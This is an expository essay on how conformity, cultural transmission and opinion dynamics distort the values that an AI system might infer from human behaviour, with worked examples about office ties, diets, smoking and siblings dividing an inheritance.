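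Copying can also make a choice seem to express who somebody is. In another of their simulations, people have a fixed trait and mostly know others who share it. Their initial choices are random. At each step, one person copies a random neighbour or, very rarely, does the opposite. The trait has no effect on anyone's choice, yet after 3,000 steps one choice is visibly associated with one value of the trait. Within a single run, the association was statistically significant in one direction and later in the other. A system that learned a demographic group's values from such data would infer a taste the group did not have, and might infer the opposite taste a year later.

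Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even knowing exactly how someone behaves in every situation is not enough to infer what they want. They divide behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. York's ties would fit staff who like ties and wear them for that reason, staff who hate ties and reliably choose what they hate, or staff who want nothing and wear them anyway.

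Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the odd ones. Reversing both the reward and the planner produces the same behaviour and takes only a few extra lines of code, so an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person is more complicated than some absurd ones, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail.

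They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. Brock and Durlauf's choice rule is an assumption about the planner. It specifies how people turn private utility and expectations into choices, and leaves only the strength of each to estimate.

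### What does help

Manski thought that behaviour alone was too weak a basis for firm conclusions, and that experiments and people's own statements would have to supplement it. An anonymous ballot is one way to get such statements. If the company asked all employees whether they would wear a tie if nobody minded, and they answered truthfully, 55 per cent in each office would say no. To answer truthfully, they would have to trust that the ballot was anonymous. A ballot does not remove the effects of habit, or of a belief that colleagues who wear ties must know something about the clients.

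Comparing groups helps if there is reason to think their private tastes are alike, for instance because the company assigned new staff to Leeds and York at random. In Leeds, m is about 1.7 higher than in York and the log-odds are about 5.1 higher, so each unit of m adds 3 to the log-odds. Subtracting 3 × 0.894 from Leeds's log-odds of 2.88 gives 0.2, the correct private log-odds. The same calculation for York also gives 0.2.

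Without random assignment, the learner has to rely on recorded differences between people, such as age or income. Brock and Durlauf found conditions under which these are enough to recover private utility and the strength of conformity, up to a common scale. People's unrecorded reasons must be unrelated to their recorded characteristics, to those of their group and to one another's reasons. People must also have correct expectations of one another's choices, and the recorded characteristics must vary widely enough, both within at least one group and between groups. Recovery is easier with a yes-or-no choice than with a formality score, because the average choice, m, cannot go above 1 or below −1. As the average age in an office rises, m levels off, so the learner can distinguish the effect of colleagues' choices from the effect of their ages.

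The requirement about unrecorded reasons is the hardest to meet. By following the same offices for years, researchers can learn how strongly people conform, even if the offices differ in lasting, unrecorded ways. But according to Blume and colleagues, they cannot learn from this whether the lasting part of each office's behaviour comes from, for example, the staff's taste or a strict manager.

They also describe signs of conformity that require weaker assumptions. If younger people are less keen on ties, and unrecorded differences between offices tend to reinforce the effect of age, offices with younger staff should on average have fewer ties. If they have more, conformity must be strong enough to sustain several equilibria. Another sign is that offices with similar staff split into two clusters, one with many ties and one with few. Neither sign measures J, but either would give a learner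 reason not to take choices at face value.

The most direct test is to change only what people expect of others. Suppose the York staff come to believe that half their colleagues will leave their ties at home tomorrow. Then m is 0, the conformity term disappears, and 55 per cent go without a tie, as they would if nobody conformed. Since that is above the tipping point, York will go on to become like Leeds. If they expect only 30 per cent to go without, about 27 per cent will, and the office will return to where it was. Either result would help a learner measure J, as long as the news did not also change people's minds about ties. Surveys that ask people what they expect others to do can help in a similar way, because the learner then does not have to assume that expectations are correct.

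Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011), in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, applied extensions of Brock and Durlauf's model to smoking among American pupils in grades seven to twelve in 1994–95. They estimated that friends and the school as a whole both had strong effects on whether pupils smoked. Of the 41 schools for which they computed all the equilibria, 40 had more than one. About 15 per cent of smoking was due to schools not being at their lowest-smoking equilibrium.

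Actual smoking was about 70 per cent lower than in a simulation where pupils did not care what their peers did. At that ratio, a school where 15 per cent of pupils smoked would have had about 50 per cent smoking if pupils had ignored one another. So a learner that inferred preferences directly from behaviour would have badly underestimated how many pupils were privately inclined to smoke.

The estimates do not account for the possibility that smokers choose one another as friends, the problem Shalizi and Thomas describe, though Bisin and colleagues mention preliminary results suggesting that such selection makes little difference. The 70 per cent figure is also less certain than the evidence that peers matter. No school has pupils who are indifferent to one another, so the figure depends on the model being right about a situation nobody has observed.

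### When people want to fit in

People's private values are not always better for them than the values they act on around others. Few parents would want an AI system to correct for conformity and help the other pupils to start smoking. Wanting to fit in can also be a value worth serving. An assistant that picks clothes for a new employee in York should probably pick a tie, because the employee would feel out of place without one.

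As with the side of the road, a custom that newcomers should follow may be wrong for a new office to adopt. A learner that stored h and J separately could give the right advice in each case. It would still have to decide how much weight to give J, which covers both enjoying a shared custom and fearing ridicule.

If people gain J from matching a unanimous office and lose J from standing out in one, their average utility in York is 1.21, compared with 0.70 if they do not care what others wear. If instead they gain nothing by matching and suffer a penalty that grows with their distance from the average, (J/2)(choice − m)², they make exactly the same choices, but their average utility is −0.02. An assistant that helps them fit in is providing something they enjoy in the first case and helping them avoid a punishment in the second, and it cannot tell from what they wear which case applies.

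## Theory: how values are passed on and what selection favours

The staff in Leeds and York had the same private taste in ties, whatever their colleagues wore. But someone who grows up among people who wear ties may come to like them, and would then sincerely express a preference in an anonymous ballot that they would not have had if they had grown up elsewhere. Models of cultural transmission describe how people acquire values from one another and how common each value becomes as a result.

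*Cultural evolution* (Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2024) traces the field to models that Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman began publishing in 1973, which used methods from population genetics and epidemiology. In a 1985 book, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson added rules about what and whom people prefer to copy. Most of these models treat a value as something a person either has or lacks, and track how the share of people who have it, p, changes from one round of copying to the next. A round can be a generation, if children copy their parents, or a day, if friends copy one another.

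### Copying at random

Under unbiased copying, each person adopts the value of a random person from the previous round. *Chapter 1 Unbiased transmission*, part of an online textbook, uses diet as an example. Suppose 5 of 100 villagers think it is wrong to eat meat. Each person in the next round has a 5 per cent chance of copying one of them, so the expected number with this view is again 5, but the actual number might be 3 or 8. These random changes accumulate over many rounds, a process called drift, until everyone holds the same view.

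By then, everyone's view goes back through a chain of copying to one villager in the first round. Each of the 100 is equally likely to be that villager, so the chance that the whole village becomes vegetarian is exactly 5 per cent. If it does, that is no evidence that vegetarianism suits the villagers or benefits them.

Drift is slow in large populations. When the vegetarians do take over a village of 100, they need about 195 rounds on average, and this time grows in proportion to the population. In a country of 50 million, chance copying would change very little in any period that matters, unless most people copy the same few people.

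Drift also tends to eliminate rare traits first. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested this on series of language models, each trained on text written by the previous one. With a simple model that predicts each word from the previous two, about four fifths of the rare words disappeared in twelve generations. The mathematics of drift predicted the share of rare words left to within three percentage points throughout, with nothing fitted to the results. When a tenth of the text in each generation was fresh human writing, about half the rare words survived. Le studied words, not values, but an opinion that few people express may be at similar risk.

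### Copying the majority

People may also favour whatever is common. In *Model 5*, part of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, each person consults three others at random. If all three agree, the person adopts their view. If two of the three are vegetarians, the person becomes a vegetarian with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D is the strength of the bias towards the majority. At D = 0 this is random copying, and at D = 1 people always follow the majority of the three. Adding up all the possible trios, weighted by how likely each is, gives the share of vegetarians in the next round:

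p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so the majority grows. With D = 1, a village that starts with 55 per cent vegetarians reaches 99.9 per cent after eight rounds, and one that starts with 45 per cent falls to 0.1 per cent. The final share therefore shows only which view started with a majority.

When there are more than two views, one can take over without starting with a majority. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* reports that when people consult three others, the view that starts out most common takes over. If 30 per cent of a village were vegetarians and the rest were divided among three less popular diets, everyone would end up vegetarian.

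These people change their minds, unlike the York staff who wore ties they disliked. A learner that asked them in confidence would therefore recover their private values correctly, but those values would still reflect an early lead.

A majority's lead is sometimes informative. If each of 101 villagers first considers the question alone and has a 55 per cent chance of getting it right, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, and copying then spreads its answer to the others. But copying spreads the majority's answer just as efficiently if the lead came from chance or from whoever founded the village. Laboratory experiments have found that people favour majorities in this way, but the experiments don't show how majorities in real societies arose.

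Majority copying also keeps groups different from one another. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021) gives the example of one group in which 40 per cent of members cooperate and another in which 60 per cent do. The first moves towards no cooperation and the second towards full cooperation, so competition between groups has larger differences to act on.

Selecting training data can have the same effect as majority copying. When Le repeatedly retrained a small pretrained model on the half of its output to which it assigned the highest probability, 5 per cent of the rare words remained after ten generations. When Le kept a random half instead, 57 per cent remained.

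A learner cannot always tell from the share of people holding each variant which rule people use when copying others. *Unbiased Cultural Transmission in Time-Averaged Archaeological Assemblages* (2012) points out that if some people favour the majority and others favour novelty, the two tendencies can cancel out, so the population looks as if everyone copied at random.

### Copying the successful and the prestigious

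Suppose instead that people choose whom to copy in proportion to how well others are doing, and that vegetarians do better than meat-eaters by a fraction s. The odds of being a vegetarian, p/(1 − p), then grow by a factor of 1 + s in each round. If s is 2 per cent, vegetarians take about 232 rounds to go from 1 per cent of the population to 50 per cent, and another 232 to reach 99 per cent. If a round is a generation of 25 years, reaching 50 per cent takes about 5,800 years.

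So a value that 1 per cent of people hold may serve them better than the one that the other 99 per cent hold, and be rare only because it is newer. Even a value with a 2 per cent advantage has about a 96 per cent chance of dying out through bad luck if it starts with a single person in a large population.

Changes in a value's share are more informative than the share itself, but they may not show why the value spread. *Model 3*, from the same tutorial, has a nearly identical formula for traits that are attractive in their own right, such as a memorable story. It produces the same S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Vegetarianism could follow this curve whether it spread because it made people healthier or because vegetarians told better stories. The tutorial warns that other processes also produce such curves, sometimes without any copying.

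Conformity can stop a useful value from spreading. *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks* (2009) combines the two kinds of copying in one equation, which in the notation used here is

rate of change of p = p(1 − p)[s + D(2p − 1)]

If s is 0.02 and D is 0.1, the expression in square brackets is positive only when p is above 40 per cent. Despite its advantage, vegetarianism would spread only if more than that share of the village were already vegetarian. If D were below 0.02, it could spread from any starting share.

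When people copy the successful, only behaviour that benefits the person doing it spreads. Where cheats earn more than honest people in the same village, cheating spreads, even if everyone would be better off without cheating.

Success is often hard to see or explain, so people rely on prestige and copy those whom others respect. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) reviews evidence that people are more likely to imitate someone who has high status, resembles them or is good at the task. It suggests that people acquire values from the same kinds of people. Values here are things wanted for their own sake, as when a child who has watched others earn plastic discs starts to want the discs.

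Prestige can spread a value much faster than usefulness can. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population are monks, all of them vegetarians who never change their minds, and that nobody else is a vegetarian. In each round, everyone else copies a monk with probability 10 per cent and otherwise copies somebody at random. After seven rounds, more than half the population is vegetarian, even if the diet benefits nobody. A system that learned values from this population would mostly be measuring the prestige of monks.

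Rigoli and Lennon also describe how punishment can create a value. A serf in medieval France who had seen the local lord punish disobedience might come to value obedience for its own sake. The serf would then favour obeying even if nobody were watching, so obedience would count as a private value even though punishment had produced it. Rigoli and Lennon expect such values to change when the structure of society changes, but only gradually, because people also keep imitating one another.

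### Rogers' paradox

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers found that copying others might not raise people's average success at all, even in a dangerous or puzzling world.

*Model 18* works through a version of his argument. Suppose that people need to know which mushrooms are safe, and that knowing is worth 1. Individual learners try to find out for themselves. They succeed half the time and lose 0.2 whether or not they succeed, so they gain 0.3 on average. Copiers do what a random member of the previous generation did, and lose nothing by copying. The environment changes in one generation out of ten, and everything the previous generation knew becomes wrong. People who do better have more children, who learn in the same way as their parents.

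While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who learned for themselves, so they do well and multiply. As they become more common, more of them copy other copiers, whose knowledge may be out of date. They stop increasing when they are right only 30 per cent of the time, because they then gain 0.3, the same as individual learners. By this point about five sixths of the population are copiers, but the average gain is still 0.3, as it would be if nobody copied. If the environment never changed, copying would take over and everyone would be better off.

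The mixed population is worse for a system that learns from behaviour than for the people in it. If everyone learned individually, half of them would be right, but in the mixed population only a third are. For the people, this loss is offset because most of them no longer spend effort finding out what is right. The system doesn't share that benefit, because it learns only from what they do.

People can escape the paradox by copying first, checking whether what they copied works, and finding out for themselves if it does not. They can check this way when learning which mushrooms to eat, because the effects appear within days. The effects of a way of raising children take decades to appear, and people may disagree about which effects are good.

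*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to a simulated population of this kind. After each step, the AI's chance of being right was set to the population's average, and anyone could copy it without penalty. On average, 58 per cent of people ended up well adapted to their environment, with or without the AI. Making it less attractive to copy other people did not change this. Withdrawing the AI whenever people would do better on their own did not change it either, though people then used the AI much less.

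Two changes did help. In the first, people checked the AI's output and learned individually if it was wrong, though this helped less when the environment changed very fast. In the second, the AI investigated the world itself, which helped if it could do so reliably and with few resources. An AI that often reached wrong conclusions made people worse off unless they checked its output. Collins and colleagues also simulated a loss of skill, in which each use of the AI cut a person's ability to learn alone by a tenth, so seven uses more than halved it. This cancelled part of the benefit of checking, but people did well again if they could also learn from other humans.

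Developers also train current AI systems on problems with checkable answers, so these systems do not only average what people know. Questions about values seldom have checkable answers, so a reward model trained on people's ratings is closer to the AI that only copies.

Le extends the argument to models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. People can either find out a fact for themselves, which uses up a fraction c of the benefit of being right, or ask the model, which uses up none of it. They switch between the two until both leave them equally well off, which happens when the model is right with probability 1 − c. If c is 0.3, the model ends up right 70 per cent of the time, however well its developers built it. To keep accuracy at that level when 5 per cent of facts change between one model and the next, about 12 per cent of the training text must come from people who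 found out for themselves. If models write half the text directly, about a quarter of people must find out for themselves.

The conclusion that nobody gains depends on it being equally hard for everyone to find things out for themselves. When the difficulty varies, Le finds that the people who would struggle most benefit from the model. The analysis also assumes that there are facts to discover, but the same thing could happen with moral views if people who once worked out their own began asking a model that had learned from their predecessors.

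### What survives repeated learning

People often cannot copy a value directly, because they see only what others do and have to infer the value behind it. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, modelled a chain of people who each learn a language from the previous person's utterances. The mathematics applies equally to values. Each learner has a prior, the probability they give to each possibility before seeing any evidence, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

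P(view | behaviour) = P(behaviour | view) × P(view) / P(behaviour)

Suppose that each learner starts out 80 per cent confident that eating meat is acceptable, and then watches the previous person eat one meal. Nine times out of ten, the meal fits that person's view. After seeing a meal with meat, the learner is 97 per cent confident that meat is acceptable, and after a vegetarian meal, 31 per cent. The learner then adopts one of the two views, each with a probability equal to their confidence in it.

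If the chain starts with a vegetarian, the first learner has a 37 per cent chance of accepting meat, and the fifth has a 77 per cent chance. For later learners, the chance approaches 80 per cent, the prior. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chain converges to the prior whatever the first person believed and however much each learner observes, as long as it can move between all possible views. The first person's influence fades because their behaviour is a single piece of evidence, whereas the prior affects every learner.

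More evidence does slow the chain's approach to the prior. If each learner watches ten meals instead of one, the chain takes about 290 learners to get halfway there. At 25 years per learner, that is more than 7,000 years, so values that people can observe many times may preserve traces of their origins throughout recorded history.

The result also depends on how people choose between views. If they always adopt the more probable one, a single meal determines which view each learner adopts in this example, and in the long run each view is held half the time, despite the prior of 80 per cent. With a prior of 95 per cent, one vegetarian meal is never enough to change a learner's view, so every learner accepts meat. The share of people who hold a view can therefore be lower or higher than its prior probability. If people have different priors, those with the most extreme ones can distort the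 outcome for everybody.

When a chain does converge on the prior, what people find easy to believe determines where it ends, whatever its history. Such convergence would normally suggest that a value reflects something lasting, and here the lasting thing is the prior, which could be a sensible expectation or a prejudice. Griffiths and Kalish stress that a prior need not be innate, since it can also reflect the limits of memory or what people have learned about other subjects.

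Cultural attraction theory, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber and others developed, applies a similar idea to culture in general. People rarely copy a story or a rule exactly. They reconstruct it, and their changes tend to move it towards certain forms, called attractors. If a storyteller forgets to include the grandmother's rescue from the wolf in *Little Red Riding Hood*, listeners will probably put it back when they retell the story.

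On this theory, a tradition can be stable even if people copy it badly. If everyone who passes on a rule moves it a tenth of the way towards an attractor, only about a tenth of its original distance from the attractor remains after 22 retellings. So when unrelated societies share a moral rule, the reason may be that the rule works well or that human minds readily reconstruct it. Some philosophers use the second possibility to argue that such agreement is poor evidence of moral truth.

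### Can norms be wiser than the people who follow them?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that traditions can protect people who don't know why they work. In his book *The Secret of Our Success*, he describes how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, separate the liquid from the solids, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, so a cook who only boiled the root would notice nothing wrong, and the slow poisoning could take years to appear.

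The recipe could have evolved without anyone understanding this. Households whose methods removed more of the cyanide would have been healthier, and others could copy everything they did, including steps that seemed pointless. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, begin by asking how humans, who are weak, slow and bad at climbing, came to live everywhere from the Arctic to the Australian deserts. Henrich thinks that know-how of this kind explains it.

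If he is right, a learner should not discard a norm just because nobody can justify it. Even careful reflection might lead people to drop the two-day wait. But the manioc recipe is a favourable case for selection, because the danger stays the same for centuries, the people who follow the recipe get the benefit, and others can see who is healthy. A norm about how to treat servants, for example, may benefit people other than those who have to follow it.

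Inherited knowledge can also decay. In another of Henrich's models, people copy the most skilled person they know and usually fall short, so a small population gradually loses its most difficult skills. He used the model to explain why the Tasmanians' toolkit shrank, but Nichols and colleagues note that critics dispute the evidence for this.

The economist Robin Hanson agrees that selection on copied behaviour made humanity successful, but argues in *Our Big Oops* that it no longer works for many norms. Selection needs many different cultures, and unsuccessful ones must disappear faster than the environment changes and norms drift. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often destroyed the unsuccessful ones. Since then, he says, they have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into one culture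 that the world's elites share. Cultures now rarely disappear through such disasters, the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival.

Hanson applies this to norms that are hard for anyone to change alone, not to technology or business methods, which individuals and firms can still vary and test. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises the biological analogy behind his argument, which is that selection between species matters more than selection within them. He sees falling fertility as the clearest sign of trouble. He expects the world's population and economy to shrink, innovation to stop, and small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish to take over eventually. A group of 400,000 that doubled every twenty years would reach eight billion in under 300 years, but to keep doubling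 it would have to maintain its birth rate and keep its children in the group as it grew.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as going wrong. Selection favours norms that survive and spread, and in Hanson's peasant cultures it came with famine and war. Someone who cares about what people would value on reflection could welcome some of the changes that worry him, such as more leisure and democracy. Hanson replies that a lineage that dies out cannot achieve anything else its members care about. But values can outlive a lineage, because people also pass them on to other people's children. A value whose holders have 20 per cent fewer children than others can still spread if persuasion raises the odds that someone holds it by more than 25 per cent in each generation.

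Hanson also uses "drift" to cover more than chance, including a predictable return to the habits of our foraging ancestors as wealth relaxes the pressures that turned them into farmers. Chance copying alone could change the norms of billions of people in a few centuries only if most of them copied a small number of others. His argument about random change therefore depends on how closely the world follows its elites and how closely those elites follow one another.

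People can also judge norms by their effects, as Smith argued about norms within groups, without waiting for a culture to collapse. Chemists can now measure the cyanide in manioc, so cooks can find out which preparation steps remove it. A norm that almost everyone shares is harder to test, because there are few people without it to compare against. A learner might therefore trust present practice more where people have tried alternatives and could see the results, and less where a whole society changed together.

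Henrich's and Hanson's arguments also rely on selection having been strong in the past. If a norm raised a group's success by only 2 per cent per generation, it would have needed 5,800 years to spread from 1 per cent of groups to half of them, which is longer than writing has existed. If selection was that weak, many old norms could be accidents that it never had time to remove. Evidence on how often groups died out, and on whether traditions lasted longer where ancestral climates were stable, can help show how common such accidents are.

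## Theory: how opinions change through contact with others

People sometimes move only partway toward another person's values. Someone whose friend argues for giving more to charity may decide to give a little more, without going as far as the friend. Many models of opinion dynamics allow for this by treating an opinion as a position on a scale. In *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) define an opinion as a subjective view, as opposed to a statement whose truth does not depend on who makes it. They add that researchers often model values and norms in the same way.

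### Averaging

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have jointly inherited some money and are discussing what share to give to charity. Ann wants to give all of it (1), and Ben and Cara want to give none (0). After each conversation, each person adopts a weighted average of the three opinions, using the weights in the table.

| | Weight on Ann | Weight on Ben | Weight on Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
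| **Ben** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Cara** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The statistician Morris DeGroot published this model in 1974 to describe how experts might pool their judgments. If w_ij is the weight that person i puts on person j, the rule is

x_i(t + 1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

After one conversation, Ann is at 0.8 and the other two are each at 0.4. After two, she is at 0.72 and they are at 0.56. The gap shrinks by 60 per cent with each conversation, and all three approach 2/3, although the average of their initial opinions was 1/3.

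The final opinion is itself a weighted average of the first ones. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, call these weights influence, and calculate them from the equation

s_i = Σ_j s_j w_ji

People are therefore influential if influential people pay attention to them. Ann's influence is 2/3, and Ben's and Cara's are 1/6 each. If Ben had been the one who wanted to give everything away, the three would have agreed to give away a sixth.

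A pollster who arrived after these conversations would find everyone agreeing on 2/3. That result would reflect people's influence as well as their first opinions, and knowing the weights would not be enough to separate the two. If Ann had started at 1/2 and the others at 1, the group would also have ended at 2/3, even though its first opinions averaged 5/6. A pollster who arrived before everyone agreed and knew the weights could work backwards to the first opinions. But each step back multiplies the gaps between people, and any errors in measuring those gaps, by 2.5, so an error grows nearly a hundredfold over five conversations.

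A learner may still be right to report two thirds. All three now sincerely favour it, so it correctly records what they value today. Ben and Cara may also have had good reason to listen to Ann, for example if she knows more about what charities achieve. The number would mislead only someone who thought the three had equal influence on it.

### When a crowd finds the truth

Now suppose the siblings are estimating what their parents' house will sell for. Each first estimate is the true price plus an independent error that averages zero. Golub and Jackson proved that when people average their neighbours' estimates in this way, everyone ends up close to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero as the population grows. This is because independent errors cancel out in a large crowd unless one person's error keeps a fixed share of the weight.

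This can fail even if nobody gives much weight to any other person. Suppose that everyone in a country gives a newsreader's opinion a weight of 10 per cent and their own 90 per cent. The newsreader also keeps 90 per cent and spreads the rest over the audience. The newsreader's influence is then one half, however large the country. If the newsreader's first estimate is £20,000 too high, the final estimate will be about £10,000 too high.

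Influence can also be indirect. Suppose everyone in a long queue gives a weight of 0.8 to the opinion of the person in front and 0.2 to that of the person behind, and the person at the front gives the 0.8 to their own opinion. The person at the front then has three quarters of all the influence, even though only one other person hears them directly.

How quickly a group agrees doesn't show how accurate it is. Its members agree at once if they all adopt one person's opinion, including that person's error, and also if they all weigh everyone equally, which makes them nearly right. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* gives two conditions that together guarantee accuracy in large populations. Small groups must not receive vastly more attention than they give, and they must give some attention to the wider society. A later paper, *Network structure and naive sequential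 learning* (2020), is less encouraging. It shows that among people who act one after another, somebody must have disproportionate influence whenever all but a few observe more than one other person.

These results assume that the estimates scatter around a true value. The house will sell for some price, but there may be no fact about what share of an inheritance people should give away. If there isn't, the average of Ann's 1 and Ben's 0 is only a compromise, because their answers aren't errors that cancel out.

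Golub and Jackson's condition also offers less protection when there is no true value. Suppose that in a population of a million, 100,000 well-connected people together have half the influence and want to give 80 per cent, while everyone else wants to give 20 per cent. No one has more than 1/200,000 of the influence, yet the population settles on 50 per cent, although the average first opinion was 26 per cent. If they were estimating a price, the extra influence would do no harm, because each group's errors would average zero.

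Some philosophers think that moral questions have correct answers. If they are right, averaging people's moral views could help to find those answers, but only if people's errors were independent and averaged zero. People who grow up in the same society probably share many of their errors. If everyone gives too little weight to the interests of foreigners, the average of a billion people's views will also give them too little.

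### Keeping part of a first opinion

Averaging opinions leads to agreement whenever everyone hears everyone else, directly or through others, except in special cases such as two people who keep swapping opinions. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson pointed out that real communities often stay divided, and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to explain this. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) reviews the answers researchers have tried since.

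One answer is that people never entirely give up their first opinion. In a model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, person i gives it a permanent weight g_i:

x_i(t + 1) = g_i x_i(0) + (1 − g_i) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

If g is one half for all three siblings, Ann settles at 7/8 and the others at 1/4. They disagree permanently, though less than they did at first.

*Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) cites an example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which four people's opinions start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and end at about 60, 60, 75 and 75. The average rises from 52.5 to 67.5. The person who starts at 75 never moves, and each of the others gives that person more weight than anyone else. So a stubborn person can shift the average a long way without producing agreement.

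A learner has a better chance of recovering people's first opinions here than with pure averaging, because those opinions never stop affecting what people say. If it knows g and the weights, it can recover the first opinions exactly, but it usually knows neither. Ben's current opinion is 1/4, and his weighted average of the three current opinions is 1/2. If g is 0.5, his first opinion was 0, and if g is 0.8, it was about 0.19. Any g from 0.5 to 1 fits, so his first opinion could have been anything from 0 to 1/4.

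*Countering Election Sway* (2025) calls the fixed opinion "innate" and the changing one "expressed". Read that way, the fixed opinion resembles a private value, and the difference between the two resembles preference falsification. But the equation fits equally well if Ben now sincerely believes in giving a quarter. The fixed opinion also need not be innate in the ordinary sense, since he may have got it from his parents. Tomašev and colleagues note that the AI assistant in their own model acts like a fixed opinion of this kind, except that it changes as the assistant learns about its user.

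### Listening only to similar people

Another answer to Abelson is that people ignore views too far from their own. In Hegselmann and Krause's model of bounded confidence, everyone adopts the plain average of all opinions, including their own, that lie within a distance ε of theirs:

x_i(t + 1) = average of all x_j(t) with |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε

Suppose six heirs want to give 0, 10, 20, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of an inheritance, and ε is 30 percentage points. After one round, three want to give 10 per cent and three want to give 80. Their opinions then stop changing, because the two groups are more than 30 points apart and don't influence each other. The average is 45 per cent, an amount none of the heirs favours.

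If a seventh heir who wants to give 45 per cent joins the family, the people at 20 and 70 listen to the newcomer and move inwards, and the others gradually follow. After seven rounds, all seven agree on 45 per cent. A learner that recorded only the average would get 45 per cent for both families, even though everyone in the family without the seventh heir is 35 points away from that figure.

A reward model would have a related problem with the divided family. If people always choose the option closer to their own view, the six heirs will split three to three between 10 and 45 per cent, between 45 and 80, and between 10 and 80. The model would therefore give all three options the same score, and its scores would not distinguish a compromise that nobody favours from an option that half the family wants.

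In a similar model by Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues, people meet in random pairs and move their opinions towards each other if they differ by less than ε. Starnini and colleagues report that very large populations with initial opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1 reach full agreement under this rule if ε is above one half. Under Hegselmann and Krause's rule, an ε of about 0.2 is enough if everyone has many contacts. The change from clusters to agreement is irregular, so a slight increase in ε can sometimes turn agreement back into division.

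Tolerance can also vary between people. Flache and colleagues describe simulations in which a few extremists at both ends listen to almost nobody, while moderates listen widely. Because only the moderates change their opinions, nearly the whole population can end up at one extreme, even though opinions were evenly balanced at the start. A learner would then find an almost universal extreme view that had spread because its first holders were the least willing to listen.

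### Copying one person at a time

Some questions have no middle position. If the siblings must give away everything or nothing, they cannot average their opinions. In the voter model, which probabilists developed in the 1970s, a random person adopts the opinion of a random contact at each step. If everyone is equally likely to copy everyone else, an opinion's chance of spreading to everyone equals its starting share, as with other unbiased copying.

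When some people have more contacts than others, an opinion's chance of taking over is instead its holders' share of all contacts, so a view held by a well-connected tenth of the population might have a 40 per cent chance. If the siblings copy one another with the probabilities in the table of weights, there is a 2/3 chance that Ann's view wins and all three end up wanting to give everything away. Otherwise they all end up wanting to give nothing. That 2/3 is also Ann's influence in DeGroot's model, where it determines the compromise the siblings reach by averaging.

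A few people who never change their minds can prevent agreement. If a town of 10,000 has ten such people on each side, and anyone may copy anyone, support for each side fluctuates around one half indefinitely, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. According to work that Starnini and colleagues review, the size of these swings depends on the number of stubborn people, not on the size of the population. A learner that polled the town twice, some years apart, might find 40 per cent support and then 60, and infer a change in values when people had only been copying each other.

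### Values that come in packages

In 1997 the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked why differences between people don't all eventually disappear if people become more alike when they interact. His model of cultural dissemination gives people several traits. Neighbouring villages, for example, might each have a diet, style of dress, music, religion and politics. The chance that two neighbours interact equals the fraction of traits they share, so neighbours with nothing in common never interact. When two neighbours interact, one copies a trait on which they differ from the other. Villages that share two of the five traits have a 40 per cent chance of interacting at each opportunity. After one copies the other, they share three, and the chance rises to 60 per cent.

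Every interaction makes two neighbouring villages more alike, but a village that copies one neighbour can lose the last trait it shared with another. The process stops when every pair of neighbours shares either all their traits or none. The villages may then all have one culture or be divided into several regions, each with a single culture.

Within each culture, certain traits occur together. If everyone who dresses formally is also a vegetarian, a learner could predict people's diets quite accurately from their clothes. But the two traits may be unrelated, and in another run of the same model, the vegetarians could dress casually. A system that treated the combination as a coherent set of values might assume that a newcomer who dresses formally would object to eating meat.

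### One beginning, several endings

The table compares what happens to the siblings under four of these rules. In each case Ann starts at 1 and the others at 0.

| Rule | Ann | Ben and Cara | Average in a later poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Averaging, but keeping half of one's first opinion | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Bounded confidence, with ε = 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
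| Copying one person at a time | 1 or 0 | Same as Ann | 1 or 0 |

In this example, only bounded confidence preserves the average of the siblings' initial opinions, because those opinions are too far apart for the siblings to influence one another. In the other cases, a learner would need to know which rule the siblings followed to infer their initial opinions from the poll.

But different rules can produce the same poll. Suppose a learner finds Ann at 7/8 and the others at 1/4. They may have started at 1, 0 and 0, kept half of their first opinions and finished changing their minds. They may still be in the middle of ordinary averaging, since a single conversation would take them from 1, 0 and 0 to these opinions if each moved five eighths as far as in the first example. Or they may have started at 7/8, 1/4 and 1/4 and never influenced one another, because the gap was too wide.

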